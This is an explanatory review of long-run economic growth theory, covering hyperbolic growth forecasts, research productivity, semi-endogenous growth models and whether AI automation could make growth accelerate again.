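The best-known attempt to explain both records together is the blogger Scott Alexander's 2019 essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. Alexander plots how long the world economy took to double at each date. For most of history, the doubling time falls along what looks like a straight line that would reach zero, meaning infinite growth, in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 it stops falling. Alexander's explanation is that technology depended on the number of people who could invent things, and that population stopped growing hyperbolically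 at about that time.

The essay also says that economists in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England, given modern methods, would all have predicted roughly the same date. We can check this with the countdown formula, in which the time left is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the growth rate. The table uses a *B* of 0.55 and growth in Roodman's output series over the period just before each forecast.

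| Forecast made in | Growth measured over | Predicted date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 1000 BCE–1 CE | about 1440 |
| 1000 | 1–1000 | about 5250 |
| 1500 | 1000–1500 | about 2600 |
| 1820 | 1700–1820 | about 2170 |
| 1870 | 1820–1870 | about 2090 |
| 1913 | 1870–1913 | about 2000 |
| 1970 | 1950–1970 | about 2010 |
| 2019 | 1990–2019 | about 2070 |

The claim that the trend was stable holds reasonably well for forecasters after 1800 but not for earlier ones. A forecaster in Roman times would have predicted infinite output by the early 1400s, and one in the year 1000 would have predicted it more than three thousand years from now. Because ancient growth rates are mostly guesswork, these early dates are only weak evidence against a stable trend, but they can't support one either.

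The chart also makes the line look straighter. Its horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which gives the 40 years from 1960 to 2000 as much space as the 120 years from 1840 to 1960. If the axis counted back from 2100, the recent points would be much closer together and the bend would look milder. Alexander's chart for income per person is even weaker, because it leaves out the periods in which income fell.

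The break doesn't depend on how we chart the data. World growth rose from 2.1 percent a year before the First World War to 5 percent in the 1960s and has been lower ever since. The date of the break is less certain, because frontier growth stopped accelerating around 1900, while postwar recovery and catch-up kept world growth rising for another six decades.

Alexander also suggests that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of total output, only whether growth produced more people or richer ones. Roodman's percentiles count against this, since output between 1820 and 1913 was high even compared with the predictions of a model in which growth accelerates.

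### Which series should count?

The case for using world output is that ideas spread between countries. Each country's growth depends partly on research done elsewhere, so a model of the United States alone leaves out much of what drives American growth. A model of the whole world avoids this problem because all research happens within it. Davidson points out that the fast growth of some small economies does not refute theories in which size produces growth, because those theories were never meant for single countries.

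Supporters of the frontier series reply that world output can keep growing quickly for decades while poorer countries copy what richer ones already know, but that its growth cannot accelerate for long unless frontier growth does too. Davidson thinks the hyperbolic story most naturally implies acceleration in both rich and poorer countries, because rich countries invest mainly in their own growth.

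Steady frontier growth is harder still to reconcile with a hyperbola because rich countries have spent a rising share of their income on research, and more countries, including Japan, now do frontier research. Growth also benefited from changes that can happen only once. Davidson cites an estimate that better use of talent accounted for 20 to 40 percent of American growth in output per person over about sixty years, as women and people of colour entered professions that had largely excluded them. Without such gains, the frontier would have fallen even further below an accelerating path.

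Defenders of the hyperbola could answer that frontier technology advances in spurts, and that catch-up growth makes up for the slower periods between them. Davidson finds this possible but awkward, because world output would follow a smooth curve only if catch-up growth sped up just when frontier growth slowed, and by the right amount. If progress is that uneven, the next spurt may be a long way off, and a forecast of the 2040s based on the curve would be unreliable.

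Frontier income is the more relevant guide to how fast living standards will rise if nothing fundamental changes, while world output is better evidence that something fundamental can change. However, much of the smoothness in the world output series before 1500 comes from guesswork.

### How far back should the data go?

The answer depends as much on the start date as on the choice of data series. Davidson refitted the hyperbolic model to world output with the early data removed, using start dates from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE. Every version predicts that growth will eventually become explosive, because the growth rate rises on average in each sample. The probability of explosive growth by 2100 is above 50 percent if the data begin in 1300 or earlier, but not if they begin in 1600 or later. When the same model is fitted to data from 1950 onward, it typically shows growth slowing and output levelling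 off.

Leaving out old data discards information, but giving ancient figures full weight assumes that farming societies grew by the same rules as modern ones. As a compromise, Davidson built a simpler model. It divides history into stretches in which world output grew by 60 percent and records how much the growth rate changed from each stretch to the next. To forecast, it starts from current growth, draws one of those past changes at random, applies it, and repeats. Unlike Roodman's model, it doesn't assume that growth will first jump back to an old trend.

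In the historical data, the growth rate rose by about 40 percent on average each time world output doubled. If that pattern continued, growth would rise from 3.5 percent today to 4.9 percent after one doubling, 6.9 percent after two and 37 percent after seven. The first doubling would take 20 years and the seventh three, and all seven would take about 65 years. The full model gives a similar median date for explosive growth, 2082, which is about 40 years later than in Roodman's model.

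The date then depends on how much we discount older data, which is a judgement about relevance that no statistical test of the series can settle. Davidson prefers to multiply an observation's weight by 0.9 for each halving of world output going back in time, so a figure from 1820 gets about half the weight of one from 2000. This moves the median to 2093, with a 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2036 and a 15 percent chance that it never comes. A factor of 0.8 would delay the median by 46 years instead of about 10, and a factor of 0.7 by 190 years. Davidson rejects factors of 0.8 and below because they let the last fifty years dominate a forecast for a much longer period.

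World output has doubled more than twice since 1970. If the growth rate rose 40 percent with each doubling, it should have more than doubled too, but it is lower than it was in the 1960s. Discounting doesn't solve this problem. In the model, this slowdown is an unlucky run within a continuing pattern, but the pattern may have ended.

### How long can a steady rate last?

A forecaster who trusts neither curve can still ask how likely a steady rate is to continue. Suppose growth stays in one regime until something changes it, and that the probability *p* of a change is the same every year. We don't know *p*, so we start by treating every value from zero to one as equally likely. After *n* years without a change, the probability of a change within the next *m* years is

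$$1 - \frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After 150 years of steady growth, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 75/226, or about one in three, that the trend will break within the next 75 years. The chance is 6 percent over the next ten years and 14 percent over the next twenty-five. These figures are one possible guide to how quickly a forecaster should move away from the current trend as the horizon lengthens.

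The change could be in either direction and of any size. A permanent fall to 1 percent and a rise to 3 percent both count, so the probability of explosive growth is only a fraction of the total.

The result also depends on the starting assumptions. If all values of *p* are treated as equally likely at first, a change every other year is as plausible as a change every century. A common alternative, which gives extra weight to values near zero and one, lowers the answer from 33 to 18 percent. Counting 150 years without a change also assumes that the American record since 1870 is one regime. If Philippon is right that the growth trend changed around 1930, we have seen only about 96 years without a change, and the answer rises to 44 percent.

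The calculation counts years, like the earlier estimate based on two jumps in 12,000 years, and would give a different result if it counted doublings of output.

The data alone favour steady or slowing growth over the next decade or two, but they can't rule out acceleration or stagnation by the end of the century. More statistical work on the same two series is unlikely to narrow that range much, because forecasts differ mainly because of their assumptions about why growth changed in the past. If growth accelerated because extra output supported more people, who then had more ideas, it should not accelerate again until something restores that link, no matter how long it accelerated before. If it accelerated for reasons that still operate, the past century is an exception to a long-run trend of acceleration.

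## Why did growth stop accelerating and settle near a constant rate?

According to the leading explanation, growth accelerated for as long as extra output supported extra people, because more people had more ideas. That link broke in the late nineteenth century, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. Since then, growth has depended on how fast the number of researchers increases. This account fits the timing of the slowdown in acceleration well, but it implies that the steady 2 percent growth of the past century is temporary.

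### How ideas and population fed each other

Ideas differ from other inputs because any number of people can use the same one at once. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of office computers. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Paul Romer showed in 1990 that this leads to increasing returns. Twice as many workers in twice as many identical factories make twice as much with the same designs, so if the designs improve too, output more than doubles.

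Kremer's theory of population growth, described earlier, combines this property of ideas with incomes that stay near subsistence. In the simplest version, a farming economy has a fixed amount of land, and output *Y* depends on technology *A* and population *L*:

$$Y = A\,L^{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here ε, a number between zero and one, is land's share in production. Income per person is *A* times *L* to the power −ε, so it falls as the land gets more crowded. Whenever income rises above the subsistence level *m*, more children survive, until crowding has pushed it back down to *m*. Population is therefore

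$$L = \left(\frac{A}{m}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

and a 1 percent improvement in technology raises it by 1/ε percent, or 3 percent if land's share is one third.

Now suppose that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can use it. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cL$$

where *c* is a constant. Since population grows 1/ε times as fast as technology,

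$$\frac{1}{L}\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\,L$$

This is the hyperbolic equation with a scale exponent *B* of 1. A population that now grows by 0.1 percent a year takes 500 years to double, then 250 years to double again, then 125.

The loop needs inputs that increase when output increases. Growth economists call these inputs accumulable. In Kremer's economy, both people and technology are accumulable. Capital is accumulable in every growth model, because people invest part of any extra output. But capital alone can't sustain growth, because each additional machine adds less output than the one before if the number of workers and the technology stay the same.

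The weakest assumption is that population adjusts quickly. Population adjusted slowly in England after the Black Death, so the loop can describe only changes over many centuries.

### When more output stopped meaning more people

The demographic transition is the shift from richer populations having more children to their having fewer. Death rates fall first, which makes population grow faster. In DeLong's textbook description, birth rates then fall rapidly too, and the transition ends with both rates low and population nearly stable.

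Davidson dates the break to about 1880. Since then, fertility in Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States has fallen despite rising incomes. The rest of the world followed later. Roodman cites United Nations figures of 4.97 births per woman worldwide in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. By then the average in high-income countries was 1.7, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population constant.

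The timing of demographic changes matches the breaks in both growth records. Frontier income stopped accelerating around 1900, two decades after fertility began to fall in the leading countries. World output growth peaked in the 1960s, the same decade as world population growth. Davidson argues that hyperbolic models have predicted too much growth since then because they assume that more output still leads to more people, so their recent failure doesn't undermine them as explanations of earlier centuries. This is reasonable, although two matching dates are not much evidence.

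But lower fertility is not enough to stop the acceleration. In Kremer's simple version, technology grows at the rate *cL*, so if population kept rising by 1 percent a year for unrelated reasons, the growth rate of technology would still double every 70 years. For the acceleration to stop, ideas must also get harder to find as technology advances.

Suppose research gets harder as technology advances, so that each 1 percent improvement in technology lowers research productivity by β percent. In Roodman's illustrative economy, capital, people and skills each have a weight of 0.3 in production, and natural resources have a weight of 0.1. If the first three grow at the same rate as output, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 10 percent, which is 1/(1 − 0.9). Research then has 10 percent more resources, so growth accelerates if β is below 10.

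If population no longer rises with output, only capital and skills respond. Their combined weight is 0.6, so output rises by only 2.5 percent and growth accelerates only if β is below 2.5. Roodman puts β at about 4.0 for the modern United States when research is funded out of output, as it is in this model. At that value, growth would accelerate if population still rose with output, but not if only capital and skills respond.

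The same arithmetic raises a problem for the account of the distant past. Land mattered far more to farmers than natural resources do to a modern economy. If its weight was one third instead of one tenth, acceleration required a β below 3, so the loop could have worked only if new ideas were easier to find than they are now. Charles Jones's 2001 model, which reproduces growth since 25,000 BCE, uses a β of only 0.5. That value may be right, but nobody has measured research productivity that far back.

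### From population growth to income growth

A theory of modern growth also has to explain why the growth rate settled near a constant instead of falling to zero. Charles Jones proposed the most influential answer in 1995. He called it semi-endogenous growth because research produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on something outside the model. In practice, that outside factor is population growth. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) point out that it is hard to think of anything else that could keep growing without being produced.

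The theory starts from an equation for new ideas:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

- *A* is the level of technology and *c* is a constant.
- *R* is the number of researchers.
- λ, above zero and usually no more than 1, allows for duplication. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make fewer than twice as many discoveries, because some of them find the same things.
- φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If it is above zero, existing knowledge helps researchers add to technology, and if it is below zero, the easiest discoveries have already gone.

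Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

$$g_A = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{\phi-1}$$

For this rate to stay constant, the growing number of researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of research. The first effect raises growth by λ times the growth rate of *R*, and the second lowers it by 1 − φ times the growth rate of *A*. If a fixed share of the population does research, *R* grows at the rate of population growth *n*, so

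$$g_A = \frac{\lambda n}{1-\phi}$$

The β used above is 1 − φ. If λ is 1, φ is −2 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 0.33 percent a year. In the simplest version of the model, income per person grows at the same rate.

An economy that departs from this rate returns to it. Suppose technology grows by 1 percent a year and a government permanently doubles the share of people who do research. If λ is 1, growth jumps to 2 percent. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, and growth drifts back towards 1 percent. Jones calculates that half of the increase is gone after 14 years if β is 3. If β is 0.2, that takes about 200 years. With a β of 3, technology ends up about 26 percent higher than it would otherwise be.

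Romer's 1990 model, and many that followed, set φ at exactly 1. A fixed number of researchers then produces a constant percentage improvement each year, however advanced technology is, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. This conflicts with the American record. The number of researchers has grown enormously since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been stable or declined.

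### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The most detailed evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research effort as research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, and research productivity as growth per unit of that effort. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

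The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), covers the whole American economy as well as particular industries and firms. Across the economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that pace, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in the same period to keep growth constant. The table shows selected results, with a range where the paper uses two measures of research.

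| Case | Period | Change in research productivity, percent a year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9 to −6.2 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1 to −3.3 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4 to +1.3 | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1 | 1.1 |

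Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, but chips have the lowest positive β because chip density grew by 35 percent a year. At that rate, a 7 percent annual fall in research productivity amounts to only 0.2 percent for each 1 percent of progress. Research productivity fell quickly because firms put so much more effort into chips, probably because better chips were useful in so many other products.

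Almost all of the 41-fold decline for the economy as a whole comes from rising research spending, since TFP growth fell by less than half. The result depends on whether the extra spending went toward finding new ideas. Firms may have spent some of it defending their market positions, and some of the measured increase may reflect informal tinkering that moved into official research departments. Only the estimates for individual technologies, such as crops and chips, partly avoid the second problem, because it is easier to identify who was working on them.

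Measured research productivity also depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage improvement as one idea, and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. If researchers made as many discoveries as ever, but each added a constant amount, as in additive growth, their productivity by this measure would still fall. This may explain how patents per unit of research can rise while growth per unit of research falls. The definition makes little difference to growth theory, because either way a constant number of researchers can't sustain a constant percentage growth rate.

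The published version lowers the estimate of β for the whole economy from 3.4 to 3.1. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, and dividing that by 3.1 gives TFP growth of about 1.4 percent a year, close to the actual US rate. The theory fits the recent past largely because β was estimated from the same data. But the calculation also shows how much TFP growth depended on research effort growing several times as fast as the population.

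### How much American growth came from temporary sources?

Research effort can outgrow population only while a rising share of people do research, and that share can't pass 100 percent. The share of life that people spend in education has the same limit. Increases in either share make a country permanently richer, but they stop contributing to growth once the share stops rising.

Charles Jones and John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, have estimated how much American growth came from these changes. When technology grows at a constant rate, its level is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power γ, which equals λ/(1 − φ) in the notation above. The contribution of ideas to growth is then

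$$g_A = \gamma\,(g_s + n)$$

where *g*ₛ is the growth rate of the share of workers who do research and *n* is the growth rate of the workforce. The first part is temporary and the second lasts as long as the workforce grows.

Jones (2002) counted scientists and engineers in the United States, Japan, France, West Germany and Britain, on the assumption that Americans benefit from ideas discovered in any of these countries. From 1950 to 1993, the number of scientists and engineers grew by 4.8 percent a year. Total employment grew by only 1.2 percent a year, so three quarters of that growth came from a rise in the share of workers doing research. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, repeated the analysis with data to 2007, and Jones's 2022 article gives a rougher version that also accounts for more people in work and a better use of talent.

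| Source of growth, percentage points a year | Jones, output per hour, 1950–1993 | Fernald and Jones, output per hour, 1950–2007 | Jones, GDP per person since 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rising research share | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Better use of talent | not estimated | not estimated | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | not applicable | not applicable | 0.2 |
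| More capital relative to output | 0.1 | about 0 | 0 |
| Growth of population or workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In all three versions, about 80 percent or more of growth came from sources that can't last. The estimate doesn't depend much on γ. When Jones varied γ from 0.05 to 0.33 in the 2002 study, the lasting part ranged from 3 to 20 percent of growth. If the research share really rose only half as fast as in the official figures, the lasting part would be about 25 percent.

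These figures assume the theory is correct. Except for the allowance for talent, they attribute all growth in technology to formal research in a handful of countries, and they cannot be used to test whether some of it would have happened anyway. When Jones attributed a quarter of growth to causes outside the model, education and research still accounted for at least 60 percent.

Jones argues that growth did not gradually fade, even though much of it came from temporary sources, because those sources increased at a steady pace. Americans gained slightly less than one year of schooling per decade throughout the twentieth century, and each year raises a worker's productivity by 5 to 7 percent. This added about half a percentage point to annual growth in every decade. The share of workers doing research also rose steadily, from a very low level. In the United States it tripled between 1950 and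 1993, but only to about 0.75 percent.

Jones calls this a constant growth path, to distinguish it from a balanced growth path, which can continue forever. An economy on a constant growth path can trace a straight line on a logarithmic chart even when its growth rate is far from its long-run rate. Jones takes the trends in schooling and research from the data, so his account doesn't explain why both rose so steadily.

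### The knife-edge problem

Most other explanations of constant growth need a parameter to take one exact value. Romer's assumption that φ equals 1 is the standard example. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate after *t* years is

$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 + (1-\phi)\,g_0\,t}$$

where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. The table shows what happens to growth that starts at 2 percent a year.

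| φ | Growth after 150 years, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.9, and infinite after 500 years |
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0.2 |

Economists call such a requirement a knife-edge condition, because any deviation makes growth explode or die out. Over 150 years, however, a φ between about 0.9 and 1.1 would produce growth nearly as steady as the American record. But there is no particular reason for φ to be near 1, and the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply a value of about −2.

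Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models, not just Romer's, needs a knife-edge condition to produce constant growth. Growiec (2010) attributes this requirement to the assumption of exponential growth itself. Some of these conditions may still be plausible, since some mechanism might keep a parameter at the right value.

Roodman reaches a similar result for an economy in which output affects every input. The growth rate *z* of each input *i* depends on the levels of all the inputs *y*:

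$$z_i = s_i\,y_1^{b_{i1}}\,y_2^{b_{i2}}\cdots + \delta_i$$

where δ is depreciation, *s* is the rate of reinvestment and the exponents *b* measure how strongly each input affects the others. If the inputs grow, the product on the right will change unless their effects cancel out. Constant growth therefore requires

$$b_{i1}z_1 + b_{i2}z_2 + \cdots = 0$$

for every input. This gives as many equations as there are growth rates, all with zero on the right-hand side. Unless the exponents happen to satisfy an exact relationship, the only solution is zero growth in everything. For plausible values even that solution is unstable, so the economy either accelerates without limit or runs down.

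Semi-endogenous theory avoids this by assuming that one input, population, grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output. The equations then have a positive solution for any φ below 1. But the theory still requires population to grow by a constant percentage, which is another knife-edge condition.

Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact, and a theory of income can start from it. He also argues that people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, whereas there is no comparable reason for ideas or skills to do so. For better education to replace population growth, for example, children whose parents had twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much from each hour at school.

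The biological argument explains why population grows by a percentage each year, but not why that percentage should be constant. Roodman points out that in the United States it fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. With γ at one third, this should have lowered long-run income growth from about 1 percent a year to about 0.2 percent, but income grew faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

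Defenders of the theory can answer that the relevant measure is the number of researchers in all the countries near the frontier, rather than American population, because ideas cross borders. That number grew by more than 4 percent a year after 1950, as Japan and Western Europe expanded their research and a larger share of workers everywhere became scientists and engineers. This is a good answer for the second half of the twentieth century, but it is harder to check for earlier periods because the main research series start in 1930 or 1950. It also means that growth stayed near 2 percent only because research effort grew fast enough to make up for slower population growth.

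### Two rival accounts

A more satisfying theory would include a force that pushes growth back towards a constant rate. Pietro Peretto's 2020 paper "Robust Endogenous Growth" proposes one. In its model, research has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate. But profitable research also attracts new firms, each of which needs its own research. This spreads total research over more products, and progress on each one stays steady. Market incentives bring in new firms at just the rate needed, so constant growth doesn't require a parameter to take an exact value.

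The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) illustrates the idea with a pizzeria that reinvests its revenue in making pizza more efficiently. Eventually customers tire of pizza and turn to hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers.

Davidson finds two of the model's implications implausible. In the model, the number of firms has to grow faster than the population, but many real industries have become more concentrated. The model also implies that output would become infinite in finite time if a government banned new firms, which would mean that ordinary competition does enormous long-run harm.

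Firm-level data also count against this explanation. If new firms absorbed the extra research, research effort and research productivity within each existing firm should have stayed roughly constant. Bloom and colleagues found large increases in research effort within the average listed American firm and large falls in its research productivity. Fewer than 5 percent of the firms had roughly constant research productivity. The sample is not representative, because it leaves out private companies and includes only firms that survived and grew. The extra research could also all have gone into improving old products, while a constant number of researchers kept inventing new ones as fast as before. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, because no existing model explains why firms would behave that way as the population grows.

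In 2000, Oded Galor and David Weil proposed a different stabilising force. In their theory, faster technological progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each of them. Lower fertility then slows progress, which causes fertility to recover and growth to pick up again. The theory has the advantage of explaining the demographic transition and modern growth together.

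The weak point of Galor and Weil's model is its prediction that fertility will recover when growth slows. Productivity growth in rich countries has been slow since the mid-2000s, but their birth rates remain well below replacement. This objection isn't decisive, because the recovery could come after a long delay. Jones's 2001 model fits the fertility evidence better, because fertility in it falls as people get richer and nothing in the model makes it recover when growth slows. Galor and Weil's model also behaves much like Romer's once the transition is over, so it has the same knife-edge problem.

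After reviewing these theories, Davidson thought it about 75 percent likely that population growth was the ultimate cause of modern exponential growth. He also found a constant rate surprisingly hard to justify, and became more inclined to see the past century as a transition between two other patterns. The evidence on research productivity supports the population explanation. Growth accounting also supports the idea of a transition, since even in the best theory of steady growth, most of the growth comes from changes that must end.

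### The slowdown that the theory predicts

If population growth and γ keep their values from the 2022 accounting, and every temporary source of growth runs out, income per person will eventually grow by 0.3 percent a year instead of 2 percent. It would then take more than two centuries to double, compared with 35 years now.

Some of the temporary sources of growth have already weakened. The rise in Americans' schooling slowed sharply for people born after 1950 and has stopped for the most recent generations in the data. Research employment in the rich countries of the OECD grew by 4.1 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 but by only 2.8 percent between 2003 and 2018. With China and Russia included, its growth slowed only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent, but Jones notes that it is unclear how much Chinese research was advancing the frontier and how much was catching up. Fernald (2016), in *Reassessing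 Longer-Run U.S. Growth*, expected American GDP per person to grow by well under 1 percent a year in the longer run, mainly because of education and demographics.

If the research share stopped rising now, growth would fall only slowly. Suppose ideas now contribute 1 percentage point of annual growth, β is 3 and population grows by 1 percent a year. Their contribution would then take about 29 years to fall halfway to its long-run level of 0.33 points.

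The research share could also keep rising for a long time. Fewer than 10 million people worldwide, or one or two in every thousand, work full-time in research. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan together, and women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. Jones estimates that a three- to sevenfold increase in the number of researchers, as poorer countries develop, could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over a century. Removing the barriers that keep women out of invention could add as much as 0.3 points in the United States. Together, these gains would offset less than half of the predicted fall from 2 percent to 0.3 percent, and they are temporary too.

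Population growth may not stay positive, however. If the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage η each year, technology approaches a ceiling:

$$A_{\text{max}} = A_0\left(1 + \frac{\beta g_0}{\lambda\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *A*₀ and *g*₀ are its present level and growth rate. With β at 3, λ at 1, current growth of 1 percent and researchers declining by 1 percent a year, technology would never rise more than 59 percent above its present level. Even in Romer's model, where β is zero, it would stop at 2.7 times that level. Jones calls this outcome the empty planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population disappears. Fertility rates in most rich countries, if they continue, lead in this direction.

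All these forecasts assume that β stays constant and that only people do research. Fernald and Jones warn that economists chose the power function for ideas largely because it is convenient and allows balanced growth. Discoveries could come in waves, get easier after some threshold, or run out. And if machines could replace human researchers, extra output could once again produce extra ideas without population growth.

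## Could AI make growth accelerate again?

In nearly every growth model, AI that could do all human work would make growth accelerate again, because people could then build workers the way they build machines. If even a few essential tasks still needed people, AI would have a much smaller effect, and growth might not accelerate noticeably for decades. Published simulations put an AI-driven growth explosion anywhere from six years away to after 2100.

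### Workers that people can build

Davidson (2021) argues that AI could restore the old feedback loop between output and ideas even if birth rates stay low. A company that replaces employees with AI systems can invest its profits in more AI systems. Labour can then be accumulated, as capital already is, so the effective workforce grows with output.

Trammell and Korinek start with the extreme case, in which machines can do everything people do:

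$$Y = bK + hL$$

Here *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of people, and *b* and *h* are what each machine and each person produces in a year. Machines can also make machines, so *b* determines how quickly their number can grow. If their owners reinvest a constant share of output, output grows exponentially without any new technology. If *b* also rises, growth accelerates. In both cases, workers' share of income falls towards zero.

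A real economy also needs land and minerals, which nobody can build. Suppose that output is

$$Y = A\,K^{a}$$

where *A* is technology and *K* now includes AI workers and robots as well as ordinary capital. The exponent *a* is the percentage by which output rises when all these inputs increase by 1 percent. As in semi-endogenous theory, 1 percent more research effort eventually improves technology by γ percent. If people invest constant shares of output in research and in *K*, a 1 percent rise in output leads to a further rise of γ + *a* percent. Growth accelerates if

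$$\gamma + a > 1$$

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives this condition and takes γ to be about 0.32, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues. The weight of accumulable inputs must then exceed 0.68. Capital alone has had a weight of about 0.35 in American private business since 1950, so without AI the economy falls well short of this threshold.

| Weight of accumulable inputs (*a*) | γ + *a* | Output growth if technology improves by 1.2 percent a year |
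|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (capital alone) | 0.67 | 1.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 2.4% |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 3.8% |
| 0.80 | 1.12 | 6% |
| 0.95 (everything except natural resources) | 1.27 | 24% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that population is constant and that technology improves at the same pace however much people spend on research. Output then grows at 1.2/(1 − *a*) percent a year. Trammell and Korinek use a weight of 0.95 because natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income. At that weight, automating production raises growth more than tenfold even if AI contributes nothing to research. They are less sure about automating research alone, because research may have limits of its own.

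With full automation, the exact value of γ hardly matters. Roodman's β of about 4.0 implies a γ of 0.25, which still gives a sum of 1.2. The value matters more for partial automation, because with a γ of 0.25 accumulable inputs would need a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.68.

AI workers might also multiply fast enough to cause explosive growth without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth passes 30 percent a year if

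$$c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where *s* is the share of output that people save and *c* is the cost in dollars of the computing and electricity needed to replace one average American worker. They use an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices they assume. A saving rate of 20 percent would then be enough, and many Western countries have saved that much. At $50,000 per worker, the required rate would be 46 percent. The calculation also assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency, and it leaves out robot bodies, which much physical work would need.

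Trammell and Korinek add that if people can build machines that do all work at some price, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable, even if they never become cheap. A robot that costs ten times as much as a worker today would break even in about 116 years if wages grew by 2 percent a year. If growth faded to 0.3 percent, as Jones's accounting implies, it would take about 770 years.

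### Weak links and infinite software

So far, machines either do every task or can make up fairly easily for a shortage of anything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, drop both assumptions. In their model, output depends on many tasks:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and αᵢ is a weight. Either people or machines can do a given task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output however abundant the others become. Jones calls these weak links. Michael Kremer built a similar model in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

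Suppose that AI made software unlimited and free tomorrow. With σ below 1, the exponent inside the sum is negative, so the terms for software tasks fall to zero and the other terms stay the same. If software receives a share *s* of all income, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. Infinite software would therefore make the country 2 percent richer if σ is 0.5, and about 0.9 percent richer at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. The table applies the formula to larger parts of the economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work receives half of all labour income, which is a third of GDP.

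| σ | Infinite software (2% of income) | Infinite cognitive work (33% of income) | Infinite amounts of inputs that receive 95% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 20 times |
| 0.75 | +6% | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

The gain from automating cognitive work is small when σ is low. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar example from Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

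These calculations cover only the immediate effect and leave out what displaced workers do next. If the people who had done cognitive work were equally good at the remaining jobs and doubled the labour available there, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19. Some would be much less productive as electricians or nurses, so the true figure presumably lies between the two. Investment in more capital would raise it over time.

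### What computers show about substitution

Jones uses weak links to explain why a 100-million-fold increase in computing power did not speed up American growth. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but as Jones points out, people still have to decide which one to invert.

The contrast between computing power and growth is weaker evidence for a low σ than it seems. If σ were 1, computers would earn the same share of income however powerful they became. With a constant share of 3.5 percent, 100 million times more computing power would have multiplied output by only about 1.9, because computers were a small part of the economy.

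The share of income that goes to computers is better evidence. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, businesses would have moved so much work to cheap computing that its share of income would have risen.

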